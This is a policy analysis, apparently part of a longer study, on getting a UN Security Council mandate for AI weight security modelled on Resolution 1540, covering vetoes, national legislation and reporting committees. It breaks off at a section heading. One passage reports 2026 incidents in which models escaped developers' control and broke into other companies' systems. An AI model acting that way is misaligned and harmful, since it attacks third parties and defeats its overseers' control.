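When testers try to steal the weights and fail, that is better evidence of security than a completed checklist, and harder to fake. It does not prove that the weights are safe, since the testers may have been unskilled or the company may have given them too little time. A government that could not find competent testers could still comply simply by banning anyone from storing covered weights in its territory until it found some. A country with no frontier developer and no large data centre would give up very little by doing this.

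## Winning adoption in the Council, and the other routes

A resolution requiring AI weight security laws would need nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) could veto it. Resolution 1540 won all fifteen votes, largely because the permanent members wanted much the same thing and the text required little of them. They don't yet agree that the Council should make rules on AI.

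### How Resolution 1540 won every vote

On 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush called at the UN General Assembly for a new Security Council resolution requiring every member to criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on its own territory. These requests became the core of paragraphs 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540. The timing was poor because six months earlier the United States had invaded Iraq, supposedly to disarm it, without the Council's approval and against the wishes of France, Russia and China.

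During the permanent members' six months of private talks, one dispute was over the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of countries that cooperate to stop and search vessels they suspect of carrying weapons materials. The United States had recently founded the group, and China did not want the Council to endorse it. The Americans dropped the word "interdict" from the draft, and paragraph 10 only calls upon states to cooperate against trafficking, within their own laws and international law.

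The ten elected members received the draft in late March 2004, about five weeks before the vote. The permanent members had already agreed, so the sponsors needed only four of the ten, but they kept revising the text through the open debate of 22 April and up to the vote. Passing with the minimum number of votes would have been a poor start for a resolution that depended on every country's parliament to pass laws.

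Many governments complained that the draft dealt with proliferation but neglected disarmament, which the nuclear powers had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In response, the final preamble repeats a 1992 Council statement that all states need to fulfil their arms control and disarmament obligations. The nuclear powers conceded little by this, since the preamble creates no new duty and they had said the same thing before. The saving clause in paragraph 5 addressed concerns about the weapons treaties. The committee was also easier to accept because it would last only two years and could not inspect or punish anyone. The Philippines, which had criticized the draft in the open debate, later co-sponsored the resolution.

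Pakistan was probably the hardest member to persuade. When it explained its vote, it acknowledged that the revisions had met some of its concerns, but said it would not accept any demand to inspect its nuclear sites. Pakistan could vote for the resolution largely because the text did not require inspections.

Fear of terrorism and the exposure of the Khan network explain why the Council acted in 2004. They also help explain why nobody voted against the resolution, but it mattered more that the resolution left governments' own weapons alone. The permanent members gave up nothing by agreeing that private individuals should not have nuclear bombs, and they already had many of the laws that the resolution demanded. Most of the new work fell on countries with few controls, and those countries could decide how much of it to do because the resolution asked for "appropriate effective" laws.

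The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a weight mandate would place its heaviest duties on companies in two countries with vetoes. That would make the permanent members harder to win over than they were in 2004. Most other governments would need to pass a criminal law and supervise a few data centres, if they have any. They might still resent rules that others had written, but they would have less to do than under Resolution 1540.

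### Council meetings on AI, 2023 to 2025

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. According to the United Nations' official summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, speakers focused on both the risks and the rewards of the technology. The Council returned to the subject on 19 December 2024, when the United States, under President Biden, held the presidency. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for international "guard-rails", and several speakers wanted a UN framework to keep countries from adopting conflicting rules. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, Russia warned against rules led by the West.

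On 24 September 2025, South Korea presided over a three-hour debate on AI, and the UN published the transcript as *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The UN's summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, reports that speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" and worried most about its military uses. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the debate as part of a wider UN effort to assess AI and consider possible limits on it. A separate UN dialogue on AI governance, open to all members, met the next day.

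None of these meetings led to a resolution. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, whose term on the Council was ending, issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The four states recognised both AI's potential and the risks of using it irresponsibly. Only these four of the fifteen Council members joined the statement, and France was the only permanent member among them.

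The main obstacle has been division among the permanent members. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, found in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (March 2026) that these divisions had limited agreement on formal texts about technology. It recommended an informal group of experts, a set of voluntary commitments and a collection of wording that the Council had already agreed. These steps are modest, which suggests that the organisation thought the Council could agree on little.

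### The two meetings of 2026

By September 2026, far more governments were paying attention to AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes that 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

France used its presidency of the Council to hold a ministerial meeting on AI on 23 September. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told reporters that France was holding the meeting because of incidents that summer in which developers lost control of models that then broke into other companies' systems. He also expected the meeting to cover malicious use by non-state actors, according to a preview in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). The Council asked what risks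 rapid advances in AI posed to peace, how states and others should respond, which diplomatic measures could contain the risks, and how to evaluate and verify models as fast as companies build them.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the four outside speakers told the Council. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, argued that companies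 should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely behind closed doors.

According to Xinhua's summary, nobody asked for laws against weight theft. Amodei's idea comes closest in form, because it is narrow and concerns a danger that the Council has already recognised, but it would restrict what people do with AI rather than require anyone to guard a model. Delangue, by contrast, wanted more open-source AI to spread capabilities beyond a few companies. A sponsor would therefore have to put weight theft on the agenda, and the incidents that prompted the meeting would give little support because none of them involved a stolen model.

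Latvia chaired an open debate on 24 November about resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Its scope ranged from early warning and mediation to peacekeeping, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026), so frontier models were only part of it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres nevertheless used his speech to call for common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of evaluating them and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility.

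India, which is not currently on the Council, told the same debate that the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors was "a matter of grave concern". ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) also reports that India demanded that the use of new technology in conflicts respect sovereignty. In 2004, India likewise took the danger from non-state actors seriously but objected to the Council's remedy. It seems likely to react similarly to a mandate on AI weight security.

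By the end of November 2026, no government appeared to have introduced a resolution requiring states to secure AI weights or imposing any other binding duty concerning frontier AI.

### What each permanent member might refuse

The United States is the biggest obstacle. Bush had asked the General Assembly for binding law, but in his speech there on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected any "globalist" scheme for controlling AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated this to the Council and said that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. According to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he told members that they could not govern technology they did not understand, and that the Council should focus on sharing good practice.

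One part of Kratsios's speech leaves sponsors of a weight mandate a small opening with Washington. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes him saying that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that other countries "should do the same for your people". Resolution 1540 also works through national laws. A sponsor could tell Washington that the mandate would make other countries prosecute people who steal weights from American companies, and that it need not require more of American companies than the leading ones are thought to do already.

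The United States would probably reply that narrow mandates grow. Resolution 1540 is evidence for this, since its committee was set up for two years and still exists after 22. The United States would most likely veto any text with an international security standard, inspections of its companies, or wording that could later justify limits on developing AI. It might also veto a text without these, to avoid the precedent. Its attitude can change with its government, as the difference between Bush and Trump shows, but a sponsor can't plan on that.

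China is more willing to see the UN regulate AI, and it has already connected AI with Resolution 1540. At a Council briefing on the 1540 Committee in March 2026, Ambassador Fu Cong warned that people could misuse AI, gene editing and synthetic biology for proliferation, and he called for global frameworks to regulate these technologies (Xinhua, *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation*, 2026). He also objected to the abuse of export controls and to unilateral sanctions imposed in the name of non-proliferation.

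This second point would affect the wording of a weight mandate. China could see a duty to license exports of weights, modelled on paragraph 3(d), as American technology controls with the Council's approval. At the September meeting, Fu accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source AI, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China would therefore probably veto a text that restricted the publication of weights, and might insist on a promise of access to AI for developing countries. It could more easily accept a duty to guard unpublished weights, because Chinese companies also have unpublished weights to protect.

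Russia objects mainly to the Council as the forum. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued in September that Western states dominate the Council and would use it to impose rules that protect their lead in AI. He wanted the subject handled by specialised bodies that are open to all states and work by consensus. РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a Russian legal news agency's report of the speech, mentions that he wants the UN's new Global Mechanism on information security to deal with AI-assisted computer attacks. Since most weight thefts would be computer intrusions, Russia could easily argue that weight security belongs there too.

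Repkin also said that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, which is compatible with a resolution that sets a goal and leaves the means to governments. At the November debate, Ambassador Vasily Nebenzya kept to general principles, saying that the UN Charter and the responsibility of states were as relevant as ever (TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*). Because Russia has no frontier AI developer, a mandate would place little burden on it and protect few of its own assets. It might abstain, or ask for something in return for its vote. Russia would probably veto a text that adopted a Western security standard or accused governments of harbouring hackers.

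France is the permanent member most likely to sponsor a mandate. In September, it argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, and so falls within the Council's purview. This is close to the argument for 1540. Barrot urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. France might still resist limits on publishing weights, because its leading developer, Mistral, built its reputation on open models.

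Britain agrees with France about the danger but has been less specific about the UN's role. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Ed Miliband's priorities as rigorous testing, government access to information about companies' activities, and better defences against misuse. He hoped for a single set of global principles and standards, and planned to pursue AI through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Britain would probably support a mandate on weight security if the United States would accept it. Miliband stressed how closely the two countries work together on testing models, and Britain would have little reason to risk that cooperation for a resolution the United States would veto.

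### Whether a duty limited to theft is narrow enough

A mandate limited to preventing the theft of weights would avoid many of these objections, because it would not slow down research, tell companies what to build or give an international body the power to approve models. None of the five permanent members has said that terrorists or criminals should have frontier models.

The most capable thieves of AI weights work for governments. A text that forbade states to steal weights would require the permanent members to restrain their own intelligence services, which none of them would want to do. A duty modelled on paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 would avoid this problem because that paragraph does not mention who the thief might be. The United States and China could then each see the duty as protection against the other without having to say so in the Council.

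Requiring developers to wait before publishing the weights of a dangerous new model would make the mandate more useful, but a sponsor would probably have to drop this requirement to win the vote. China could see it as an attack on open-source AI, and the United States could see it as the beginning of licensing.

Even a text with all these concessions would face the American objection to the Council making rules on AI, which is as much about principle as about content. A narrower text gives Washington less reason to refuse, but may not be enough to win its agreement.

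### The routes open to a sponsor

The Council resolution is one of several instruments, and they differ a good deal in who has to consent and whom they bind.

| Route | Consent needed | Whom it would bind | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New resolution under Chapter VII | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | All UN members | Under a year if the permanent members agree, then years of national lawmaking |
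| Binding addition to Resolution 1540 | The same | All UN members | About the same, or slower if states reopen the old text |
| Statement by the Council's president | All 15 members | Nobody | Weeks or months |
| Treaty | Enough states to negotiate it and bring it into force | States that join | Several years, possibly a decade |
| Agreement among host states | The states concerned, above all the United States and China | Those states | Months for a political agreement, longer for a binding one |

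A new resolution has the widest reach. Resolution 1540 took about seven months from Bush's speech to the vote, and a weight mandate could move equally fast if the permanent members wanted it. They would not all have to vote in favour, because a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. Russia, for example, could abstain to show its disapproval. If the United States abstained, it would still be legally bound, but Congress would have little enthusiasm for passing the required laws, and without them the mandate would fail to protect many of the weights it was written to cover.

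Adding weights to Resolution 1540 would need the same votes as a new resolution, so it is no easier politically. A non-binding reference to weights would be easier. Resolution 2325 (2016) already calls upon states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when they carry out 1540. A later resolution on the committee's work could mention frontier models and invite states to report how they secure them. That would give officials a reason to discuss weights without obliging any state to pass a law. China's remarks in March suggest that it might agree, at least if the text were about proliferation.

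A presidential statement is not binding, but all fifteen Council members must agree to it, so even an elected member can block it, and a reluctant government cannot abstain. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the Council was due to issue a statement on terrorism on 11 September 2026, its first on the subject in five years, after reportedly tense negotiations, partly over new wording on technology. If members argue over how to describe terrorists' use of technology, they would not quickly agree on a statement about the theft of frontier models either.

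A presidential statement could still give a later sponsor something to quote, as the 1992 statement on proliferation did for the sponsors of 1540. If one elected member blocked the new statement, the sponsor could try a non-binding resolution, which needs only nine votes and no veto.

A treaty avoids the veto and lets every country help write the rules, but it binds only the countries that join, and it takes a long time. Russia proposed the nuclear terrorism convention in 1997, and it took effect in 2007. Frontier AI would be very different by the end of a ten-year process.

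The UN Convention against Cybercrime requires its parties to make breaking into computer systems a crime, which would cover many thefts of weights, but it doesn't require anyone to protect the weights. Security Council Report notes that 72 states signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, though signatories are not bound until they ratify it. A sponsor who wants more countries to prosecute weight thieves could do a lot by persuading them to ratify.

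An agreement among the states that host frontier developers would need the fewest signatures. The precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met privately and agreed on conditions for selling nuclear technology. They published their guidelines in 1978, and dozens of other countries later joined. The rules were not legally binding, and countries outside the group resented them, but the Cold War rivals agreed to them because neither gained from an uncontrolled trade.

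The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. It was on the agenda when Trump received President Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026, the day after the Council meeting. Xi said that both countries were responsible for keeping the technology under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Center on International Cooperation describes the agreement as narrow. It is about incidents rather than weight security, though the theft of a frontier model would be an obvious thing to report through the channel.

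Asking these two governments to cooperate on weight security is awkward because each suspects the other of wanting to steal its companies' models. Neither would show the other how its developers defend themselves. They could more easily promise to hold their own developers to a minimum standard, and to warn each other if criminals obtained a dangerous model. Each might still doubt that the other was keeping its promise. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compared security agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on exports, lists robust verification among its main lessons for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it. But a country that breaks a promise to guard its own weights mostly exposes its own companies to theft, so cheating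 is less tempting than it is with a promise to disarm.

An agreement among host states would protect the original weights but do little about the countries where a thief might sell or run a copy. A Council resolution would help most there, because it could oblige every state to prohibit stealing weights, holding stolen ones and knowingly running them, and to help trace them, while the host states agreed how well developers should guard the originals. Such a resolution would require less than a full counterpart to 1540. It would also require almost nothing of American or Chinese developers, which gives it a better chance of avoiding a veto by either country.

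## Turning the mandate into national law

A Council resolution binds governments, so its requirements don't apply to a thief or a careless company until a parliament puts them into law. Under Resolution 1540, that has sometimes taken more than a decade.

### What a government has to do

A government would normally begin by checking which duties its laws already meet. For weights, the criminal ban is largely in place. Most countries punish breaking into computers and many punish stealing trade secrets, so a prosecutor could charge most weight thieves today. These laws may not cover someone who knowingly rents the thief a server, and they don't require the owner of the weights to protect them.

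The government then has to decide whether to amend several laws or pass a new one. Kazakhstan spread its controls over many laws. Its government's *Report of Kazakhstan on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2019) lists an export control act, a criminal code, a customs code, a border act and an atomic energy act, with ministerial orders for the technical rules. This keeps each rule with the officials who already enforce similar ones, but gaps between the laws are easy to miss. The Philippines put its trade controls into a single Strategic Trade Management Act in 2015. For model weights, a mixture looks best. The ban belongs in the criminal code, and a short new act could set out companies' duties, since no ministry enforces those yet.

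The technical rules can take longer to write than the act. Janice Sacedon-Dimayacyac, who runs the Philippine trade control office, told UNICRI that her country's rules took almost three years, two for drafting and one for approval and publication. Her officials studied seven foreign licensing systems and consulted industry. Kazakhstan's energy ministry issued its order on the physical protection of nuclear material 27 days after the atomic energy act of January 2016, presumably because officials had prepared the two together. Preparing the act and the technical rules together would also be a good approach for AI weight security laws.

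Each state also has to put an agency in charge. In the Philippines, a committee of 14 cabinet members sets policy, and four sub-committees help the trade control office with customs, technical classification, intelligence and prosecutions. This is understandable because many kinds of goods leave the country through many ports. A law on AI weights would cover far fewer companies, so a single agency that understands computer security could probably enforce it with some help from the police and the export licensing office.

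That agency needs the power to license and inspect the sites that hold weights and to punish violations, and the details of these powers matter. The Philippine act, for example, makes the trade control office go through a law enforcement agency before prosecutors can assess a complaint, although other Philippine regulators can usually go to prosecutors directly. Exercises with hypothetical cases exposed the problem, and in late 2024 officials were still revising the act's section on violations and penalties.

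### How long it took

| Country | Step | Date | Years after Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Export control act | July 2007 | 3.2 |
| Kazakhstan | List of controlled items | February 2008 | 3.8 |
| Kazakhstan | Orders on nuclear accounting and physical protection | February 2016 | 11.8 |
| Philippines | Strategic Trade Management Act | 2015 | About 11 |
| Philippines | First export authorisations under the act | October 2020 | 16.4 |
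| The Gambia | Workshop to find gaps in its laws | July 2026 | 22.2 |

Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer and inherited a Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, so it had a lot to guard. Its report gives the dates of the laws in force in 2019, some of which replaced older ones. Kazakhstan already had an export control law in the 1990s, it ratified an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1995, and its troops were guarding parts of the test site by 2008. The 11.8 years therefore measure how long Kazakhstan took to issue its current rules, and don't mean that its uranium was unguarded until 2016.

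The work unfinished in 2019 is better evidence of delay. Kazakhstan was still drafting tighter controls on brokers, the kind of people who had made the Khan network possible, and a bill against financing proliferation was before the lower house of parliament. Customs offices had begun to get specialised export control staff only in 2017 and 2018. Thirty-three of the 58 checkpoints on the Russian and Kyrgyz borders had fixed radiation monitors.

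In the Philippines, the delay left a gap in export controls. The licensing system covered exports worth $4.5 billion in 2021 and $14.4 billion in 2023. Sacedon-Dimayacyac credits the controls with this growth, but some of it probably came from exporters applying for licences for the first time. If so, companies were already exporting sensitive goods on a large scale before they had licences.

The Gambia was still at the first step in July 2026. The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026) describes a two-day workshop that the country's defence ministry held with the UN's disarmament office to examine its laws. The Gambia had asked the 1540 Committee for assistance two months earlier. A defence ministry official said that the country did not possess or produce weapons of mass destruction, but that its ports, airport and position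 on the West African coast made controls on trafficking essential. This is a good argument for training customs officers, but a much weaker one for writing detailed rules on guarding plutonium.

These three countries aren't a representative sample. India passed its law in 2005, about a year after objecting to the resolution. Qatar passed a trade control law only in 2024, and at the end of that year Kenya, Vietnam, Tunisia and Chile were still working on theirs, according to UNICRI. Kenya already had layered protection for nuclear material, so a country can do well on one duty while lagging on another.

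### Why some laws achieve little

Many governments have started from a model law that someone else drafted. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes toolkits from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps countries put weapons treaties into law, and a pilot project in which volunteer lawyers and students drafted trade control laws, mainly for the Caribbean. Sharing such texts has helped governments agree on what "appropriate" and "effective" mean. But a model law doesn't come with regulations, a budget or inspectors. Even the Philippines, which worked hard to adapt foreign practice to its own system, had an act in place for about four years before the controls began to operate, a delay that would not have been visible from its laws alone.

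Governments are also likely to pass the criminal ban first. A ban needs a vote in parliament and can rely on the existing police, while accounting for materials needs officials who visit laboratories year after year. Kazakhstan's report shows uneven progress. For nuclear material, it cites numbered orders on accounting and protection. For pathogens, it notes that the country ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 2007, lists several institutes and calls the legal framework "quite extensive", but it doesn't name a law that makes laboratories account for dangerous pathogens. Passing the ban first and leaving the other controls for later would do more damage with AI weights, because police can return stolen plutonium to the vault but convicting someone who stole weights doesn't recover the copies already sold.

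Other laws achieve little because there is nothing for them to regulate. Resolution 1540 gives a small country the same duties as a uranium exporter, and the Stimson Center notes that the 1540 Committee's experts have no mandate to tell a government how best to carry them out. Nobody has ranked the duties by risk, so a government tends to start with whatever it already cares about or can most easily get help with. In a 2020 survey of countries' official contacts for the resolution, only 34 of 105 replied, and many of them had trouble with reporting and were unclear about their own role. Those who didn't reply were probably no better informed.

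### What the law already says about weights

California and New York require the largest developers to explain how they secure weights. The European Union requires them to secure weights adequately, and China has general network security rules that don't mention weights.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These are developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, the framework must describe the company's practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The act sets no minimum level of security, so a company that promises little can comply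 easily. Companies may also redact details that would help an attacker, which is sensible but makes their promises harder for outsiders to judge. The California State Assembly records that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most thefts of weights. A developer must report theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, within 15 days if it "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a gang copies a model in March and sells it to someone who uses it to hurt people in October. The developer would have no duty to report the theft until October, unless the stolen model caused some other catastrophic harm first. By then, investigators would have lost months in which they might have traced the copies.

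The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 with nearly the same wording. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the security of unreleased weights. It also shortens the deadline for reports to 72 hours, but keeps the requirement that someone be hurt. Large developers must file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but it covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it works as a register rather than a security licence.

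New York chose a regulator that could make the rules stricter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and can write further rules as needed. The California agency that receives incident reports lacks such broad power. Neither state's law treats a company as a frontier developer if it only hosts someone else's model, so a data centre that stores model weights can fall outside both laws.

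The fines are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, these come to:

$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.005%

$3 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.015%

Strong weight security can easily cost more than that. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fine.

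The European Union imposes a more direct duty. Article 55 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a general-purpose model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't mention weights, but Recital 115, in the act's preamble, lists model theft and accidental leaks among the dangers and suggests "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". Courts can use the recital to interpret the article, but it creates no duty of its own. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

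It is unclear when the EU duty begins. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but under the recital, models should be protected throughout their lives. A company that kept a powerful model for its own researchers might argue that Article 55 doesn't apply yet. Thieves would find such a model especially attractive because nobody outside the company has anything like it.

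China amended its Cybersecurity Law with effect from 1 January 2026, adding an article on AI and raising fines, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the article as setting tasks for the state, such as supporting research on algorithms and promoting infrastructure. The article doesn't require developers to secure weights, but they still have the duties of all network operators, which Greenberg Traurig (2026) says the amendment left unchanged. These include taking organisational and technical security measures, putting a person in charge of cybersecurity, and keeping security logs. "Network operator" means almost any business that uses a network, so the Chinese law covers data centres that the two American laws leave out. Fines can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a company, according to Mondaq, and 1 million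 yuan for the individuals directly responsible.

If a weight mandate existed today, an EU country could report a binding duty to protect the most capable models on the market, but it would have to add that the European Commission enforces this duty and that the country's own officials may never have inspected a developer. China could report general security duties with penalties, but none written for weights. The United States could report that two of its states require the largest developers to publish a security plan and follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that both laws could become prime targets for a federal campaign against state regulation of AI. The Council binds the United States as a whole, so if the federal government struck down these laws without replacing them, the country would have little left to report except ordinary criminal law.

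### Three countries fill in the same form

Suppose three countries have to report on six duties under a mandate to secure AI weights. Country A hosts a frontier developer and has a law like California's. Country B has no developer, but foreign companies run their models in its large data centres, and its parliament has copied A's law word for word. Country C has neither developers nor large data centres. All three have ordinary laws against hacking. A duty is "empty" if it currently applies to nobody in the country.

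| Duty | A: frontier developer | B: large data centres | C: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban stealing, holding and running stolen weights | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Register copies and log access | Unmet | Unmet | Empty |
| Protect weights | Partly met: developers follow their own plans | Unmet: the copied law leaves out hosts | Empty |
| Report thefts | Mostly unmet: only if someone is hurt | Unmet | Empty |
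| Trace stolen copies and shut them down | Partly met by general police powers | Partly met by general police powers | Partly met by general police powers |
| License exports | Unmet | Largely empty: most copies come in from abroad | Empty |

All six duties have something to apply to in A. In B, one has little to apply to, though it would apply whenever a company moved a copy of the weights from B to another country. In C, four have nothing to apply to.

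B's answers are the most likely to mislead. If the form asked only whether the country had a law on securing weights, B could truthfully say yes, even though the law applies to no company there. B would need a law that applies to anyone who holds covered weights, regardless of who trained them. The Chinese approach of regulating network operators is a better starting point for B than the Californian one.

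C has the most blanks on its form and the least that could be stolen. It still needs a ban and a way to shut down stolen copies, because a thief could rent or install a few servers in any country. But C has no data centres, so writing rules on vetting their staff would waste its small justice ministry's time. The Council could delay those duties until C has data centres.

> *Illustrative clause (author's own wording):* The duties to register, protect and license covered weights apply to a State from the day anyone first holds such weights lawfully in its territory. Until then, the State shall prohibit anyone from bringing covered weights into its territory without first notifying a named authority.

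C could then comply with a few pages of law. But it might be unprepared when the first data centre opened. A notice period of six months or a year before any weights arrived would give it time to adopt rules, perhaps from a neighbour that already had working ones.

### Slow laws and short leads

Legislatures that wanted a law on frontier AI have moved faster than most of the countries in the 1540 examples. SB 53 took effect just under 12 months after it was introduced in January 2025. The RAISE Act is due to take effect about 22 months after the original bill, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) dates to March 2025. The EU took more than four years from the Commission's first proposal in April 2021, partly because negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models.

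A frontier model doesn't stay ahead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for about a year before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus caught up, and most leads since then have been shorter. For a law against theft, the more important lag is the time until anyone can download an equally good model, which Epoch AI estimated in 2024 at about 5 to 22 months. A bill like California's SB 53 takes effect about a year after it is introduced. If a model came out on the day of introduction, the law would protect it for the last ten months of a 22-month lag, and not at all if the lag were five months.

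The Philippine timetable would be hopeless for protecting any particular model. From the resolution to the first export authorisations was about 197 months:

197 ÷ 22 ≈ 9

197 ÷ 5 ≈ 39

Between 9 and 39 frontier models could therefore have come out, one after another, and stopped being worth stealing before the country issued its first licence. A country that takes 12 years to write rules for plutonium still gets most of the benefit, because plutonium stays dangerous for many thousands of years. A law on weights will nearly always be passed too late to protect the models that prompted it, so it can only protect later ones.

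Parliaments should therefore leave the definition of a covered model, including any threshold, to a regulator, who could update it within months. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the scope, but that provision was dropped. New York's regulator has broader power to make rules, though it can't change the 10^26 threshold in the statute.

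Deadlines in a mandate should also differ between countries. Twelve months would be demanding but realistic for countries with frontier developers, since California managed it, and countries with large data centres might get two years. The countries with the longest delays under 1540 include many with little to guard, and similar delays in securing weights would do limited harm if the few countries with developers acted quickly. However, those few include the governments most likely to resist a mandate, and setting a deadline would not overcome their resistance.

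Governments can act before passing a new statute. One that buys AI services can write security requirements into its next contract, and one that already has the power to license technology exports can add model weights to its control list, as the United States briefly did. Export licensing would help most with countries that are slow to legislate. If one country refused to let developers send weights to any country without a working weight security law, a country without such a law would have to pass one before its data centres could receive the next frontier model, and its data centre companies would press parliament to hurry.

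## Setting up a committee to collect reports and review progress

The 1540 Committee, made up of the Security Council's fifteen members, and its small Group of Experts track which governments have passed the laws that Resolution 1540 requires of every state. The Committee has collected a great deal of information but can do very little about what it finds. A committee on AI weights would probably start out equally weak. Secrecy would also be a bigger problem for it than for the 1540 Committee, because an accurate report on how a country guards its weights would help anyone who wanted to steal them.

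### From a national report to a published matrix

The Council asked each country to submit a first report within six months, but didn't make it compulsory. The experts use this report to fill in a matrix, a standard table with a field for every measure the country might have. For example, one field is for a law that forbids non-state actors to possess biological weapons, and another is for the penalty. By 2016, each country's matrix had 332 fields for the duties in paragraphs 2 and 3 alone.

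The *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) describes how the Committee revised all 193 matrices for its 2016 review. The experts updated the drafts in 2014 and 2015, and one of the Committee's working groups reviewed them. The Committee then sent each draft to the government concerned, considered its comments, approved a final version and published it online.

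A government's own reports may supply only a small part of its matrix. Of the 430 reports the Committee had received by April 2016, 331 dated from 2004 to 2008, and 63 governments had sent only one report. The experts therefore relied increasingly on laws and other official documents they could find themselves. According to the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011), they also prepared matrices for countries that had never reported, to make a first report easier to write. In April 2010, the chair invited all 28 of those countries to a meeting, and 12 came.

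Experts could fill in much of a matrix on weight security in the same way, because laws are public, but they couldn't learn from a statute whether an inspector had ever visited a data centre.

A government can also send the Committee a voluntary action plan that lists the gaps it intends to close. Writing one requires ministries that may rarely meet to agree on who will do what. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2022) reports 46 plans from 38 states since 2007, so about four-fifths of governments have never sent one.

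### Matching requests with offers

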